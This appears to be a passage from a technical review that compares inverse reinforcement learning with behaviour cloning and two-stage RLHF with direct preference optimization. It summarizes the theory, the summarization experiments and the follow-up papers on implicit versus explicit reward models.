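Foster and colleagues had already shown that behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities are linear in d features, apart from a normalizing constant. In the example with 1,000 states, a table of action probabilities has 3,000 free parameters, so cloning it would take roughly 300 times as many demonstrations as learning a reward with 10 features. Cloning a policy with 10 features would take about as many as learning the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable when a reward with few features explains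 the demonstrator but the policy is hard to parametrize. Cloning is preferable when the policy has few parameters and no reward in the class produces it.

They also prove that fitting any class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to their form of IRL with the rewards β log π, where π is a policy in the class and β is the noise level. Cloning is thus a case of IRL in which the reward class is as complicated as the policy class, so comparing the two methods means comparing two reward classes.

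As with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, IRL limits the learner's loss under any reward in the class, even when the demonstrator's behaviour is too complicated to reproduce in full. Simchowitz and colleagues found control problems of this kind in which the errors of cloned policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A small reward class is not enough to avoid this, because the learner also needs to know the dynamics.

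The theorem is less useful for transfer because it multiplies the squared error in each combination of weights by that combination's influence on behaviour in training. If one combination has 10,000 times less influence than another, the bound allows its error to be 100 times larger. On training roads that rarely freeze, the learner could soon match the demonstrator's driving and still be badly wrong about how much the demonstrator dislikes ice. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how closely practical IRL follows these rates.

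### Two routes to the same language model

Researchers can test this more directly with language models, because they can train a reward and a policy from the same data and the same starting network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's preferences between pairs of texts, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the preferences by supervised learning.

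The two-stage method usually works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this as odd, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data do. The paper treats the text so far as the state and adding a token (a word or part of one) as an action, with known and deterministic dynamics.

They first prove that the two routes can give identical results. A policy π assigns each complete text ξ a log-probability, which can serve as a reward:

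r_π(ξ) = Σ log π(a | s), summed over the tokens of ξ.

Direct fitting chooses the π whose r_π best explains the preferences. If the reward model can represent exactly these functions and no others, fitting it to the same preferences gives the same r_π. The soft-optimal policy for that reward gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r_π(ξ)), which is its probability under π. For example, if π gives three summaries probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and taking exponentials returns the original probabilities.

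The theorem assumes that both routes find their exact optimum. A second version adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as DPO does, and holds if the best policies lie within the policy class. Swamy and colleagues also prove a related result for learning from demonstrations with SPIN, which trains a model to prefer demonstrated texts to its own samples. A linear version of SPIN makes, on average, the same updates as ordinary supervised training, so generating samples does not help by itself.

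Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that learning a reward first and fitting a policy directly give different results in practice because judging a text is simpler than producing it. In their maze example, learning the reward requires seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing walls, while learning the policy from preferences requires knowing the best direction in every cell. If training finds a simple reward first, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. They prove that this two-stage method then gives the same answer as direct fitting restricted to those policies, provided that the policy class can represent them exactly.

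This is policy-space structuring again, but without an explicit restriction on the rewards. Reward models are usually at least as large as the policy, and in the matched setting of the theorem there are as many possible rewards as policies, so learning a reward does not mean choosing from fewer candidates. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on neural-network training tending to find simple functions even in large networks. They cite several theories of why this happens but do not measure the complexity of any learned reward.

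### Summaries of forum posts

The experiments fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using about 93,000 human preferences. One route trained the policy directly on the preferences, and the other trained a reward model first. Both used the same data and the same DPO optimizer. The reward model was the same network as the policy, with one linear layer added to produce a score. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst.

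GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts. The two-stage method led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and a reward model could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same preferences. Swamy and colleagues then changed the experiment to test possible explanations. In the bottom three rows of the table, the two-stage method started from a DPO-trained policy.

| Possible explanation | Change | Result |
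|---|---|---|
| direct training was too short | second pass over the preferences | two-stage training still ahead |
| extra samples make the search easier, even without new information | nearly three times as many training posts for the two-stage method | almost no improvement |
| reward models make better use of varied data | all pairs written by one model and labelled by GPT-4o | reward model still improved the policy |
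| judging is simpler than producing | two-word summaries | gain of about 1 percentage point |
| judging is simpler than producing | score based on words shared, in order, with a human summary | no gain |

Two other proposed explanations are that direct training fails to keep the policy close to its starting point and that a model learns more from its own samples. The first cannot explain the whole difference, because both routes used the same penalty for moving away from that point. Swamy and colleagues dispute the second, arguing that new samples add no information about what people prefer because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data.

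The last two rows of the table show tests of the paper's preferred explanation that narrow the gap between judging a summary and producing one. In one, the summary is only two words long, so writing it takalmost no planning. In the other, the score is word overlap with the human summary of each post, so an accurate judge has to know that summary, and a model that knows it can copy it. An extra round of DPO slightly improved the overlap score, so the policy had not already reached its maximum.

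Both results fit the explanation, but the changes also had other effects. In the two-word test, GPT-4o replaced the human labellers. Also, 25 very short summaries sampled with little randomness are likely to include many duplicates, so the best and worst may have been too similar for the policy to learn much from them. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had to predict the human summary from the post, so it may just have been inaccurate. A stronger test would vary the difficulty of judging in small steps while keeping summary length fixed.

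Results from varying the reward model's size also provide some support. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. This would be expected if judging is simple, but a shortage of preference data could also keep larger models from improving. The two-stage route kept roughly the same lead with smaller fractions of the data. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to disappear with unlimited data, so this result neither confirms nor refutes their explanation.

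The experiments differ from IRL in important ways. They used preferences instead of demonstrations, the test posts came from the same source as the training posts, and the dynamics of adding a token never change. Even if the explanation is correct, it covers only how much data a reward needs in a familiar setting. The retraining tests showed that even in such a setting, a learned reward can fail to train a new policy.

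### Replies and follow-up tests

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) supports part of the argument with a constructed problem where the true reward is sparse and RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn an effective reward. But the paper also shows that either method can do better with unlimited data, depending on what the reward and policy classes fail to represent. When the two classes match and neither contains the right answer, an online version of DPO can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. This could explain some of the lead in the summarization experiments even if rewards and policies were equally simple.

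Training on a model's own outputs also helps when the reward does not have to be learned. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that online and partly online training strongly outperformed offline training on instruction following and on mathematics with checkable answers. A checker supplies new information about each new answer, so the gains in mathematics do not show that a simple reward is easier to learn. A supplied reward also does not guarantee quick progress. In a small pilot, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one pass over demonstrations raised a model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning with a given reward reached only 0.314. The paper acknowledges that 15 steps is very few, so the pilot is weak evidence about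 longer training.

Later work also complicates the finding that small judges are good enough. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to judge its own answers with limited success and did not improve the policy. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the model it trains. It also compares judges built from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Those trained on other models' answers became more accurate on similar answers but did not help the policy, while one trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy. A judge's accuracy on answers like those it was trained on was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness on other answers.

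The most direct challenge comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They compare explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones, which score a text by how much training has raised its probability:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the starting model. Explicit models usually rank responses more accurately. Swamy and colleagues found the same with similar models and explained it by the extra difficulty of learning to produce good text.

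Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones without learning to generate correct answers. With β = 1, it can score every correct answer at least 1 higher than every incorrect one by raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of only about 2.7. If that probability starts at one in a billion, the model will still almost never generate a correct answer. They confirmed this in an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On test graphs, the implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never generated a correct route.

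They suggest instead that implicit models depend more on the exact words of a response, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why explicit models judge better, but does not rule out their explanation of the two-stage method. A model that recognizes correct routes but cannot produce them may still need reinforcement learning to find them.

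Razin and colleagues also tested six language models on data unlike their training data. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones when responses had been paraphrased or translated. When models trained on general conversations were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well or better. These results give no evidence that learning a separate reward helps in an unfamiliar domain, although the test measured how well the models ranked responses, not the policies that their rewards would produce.
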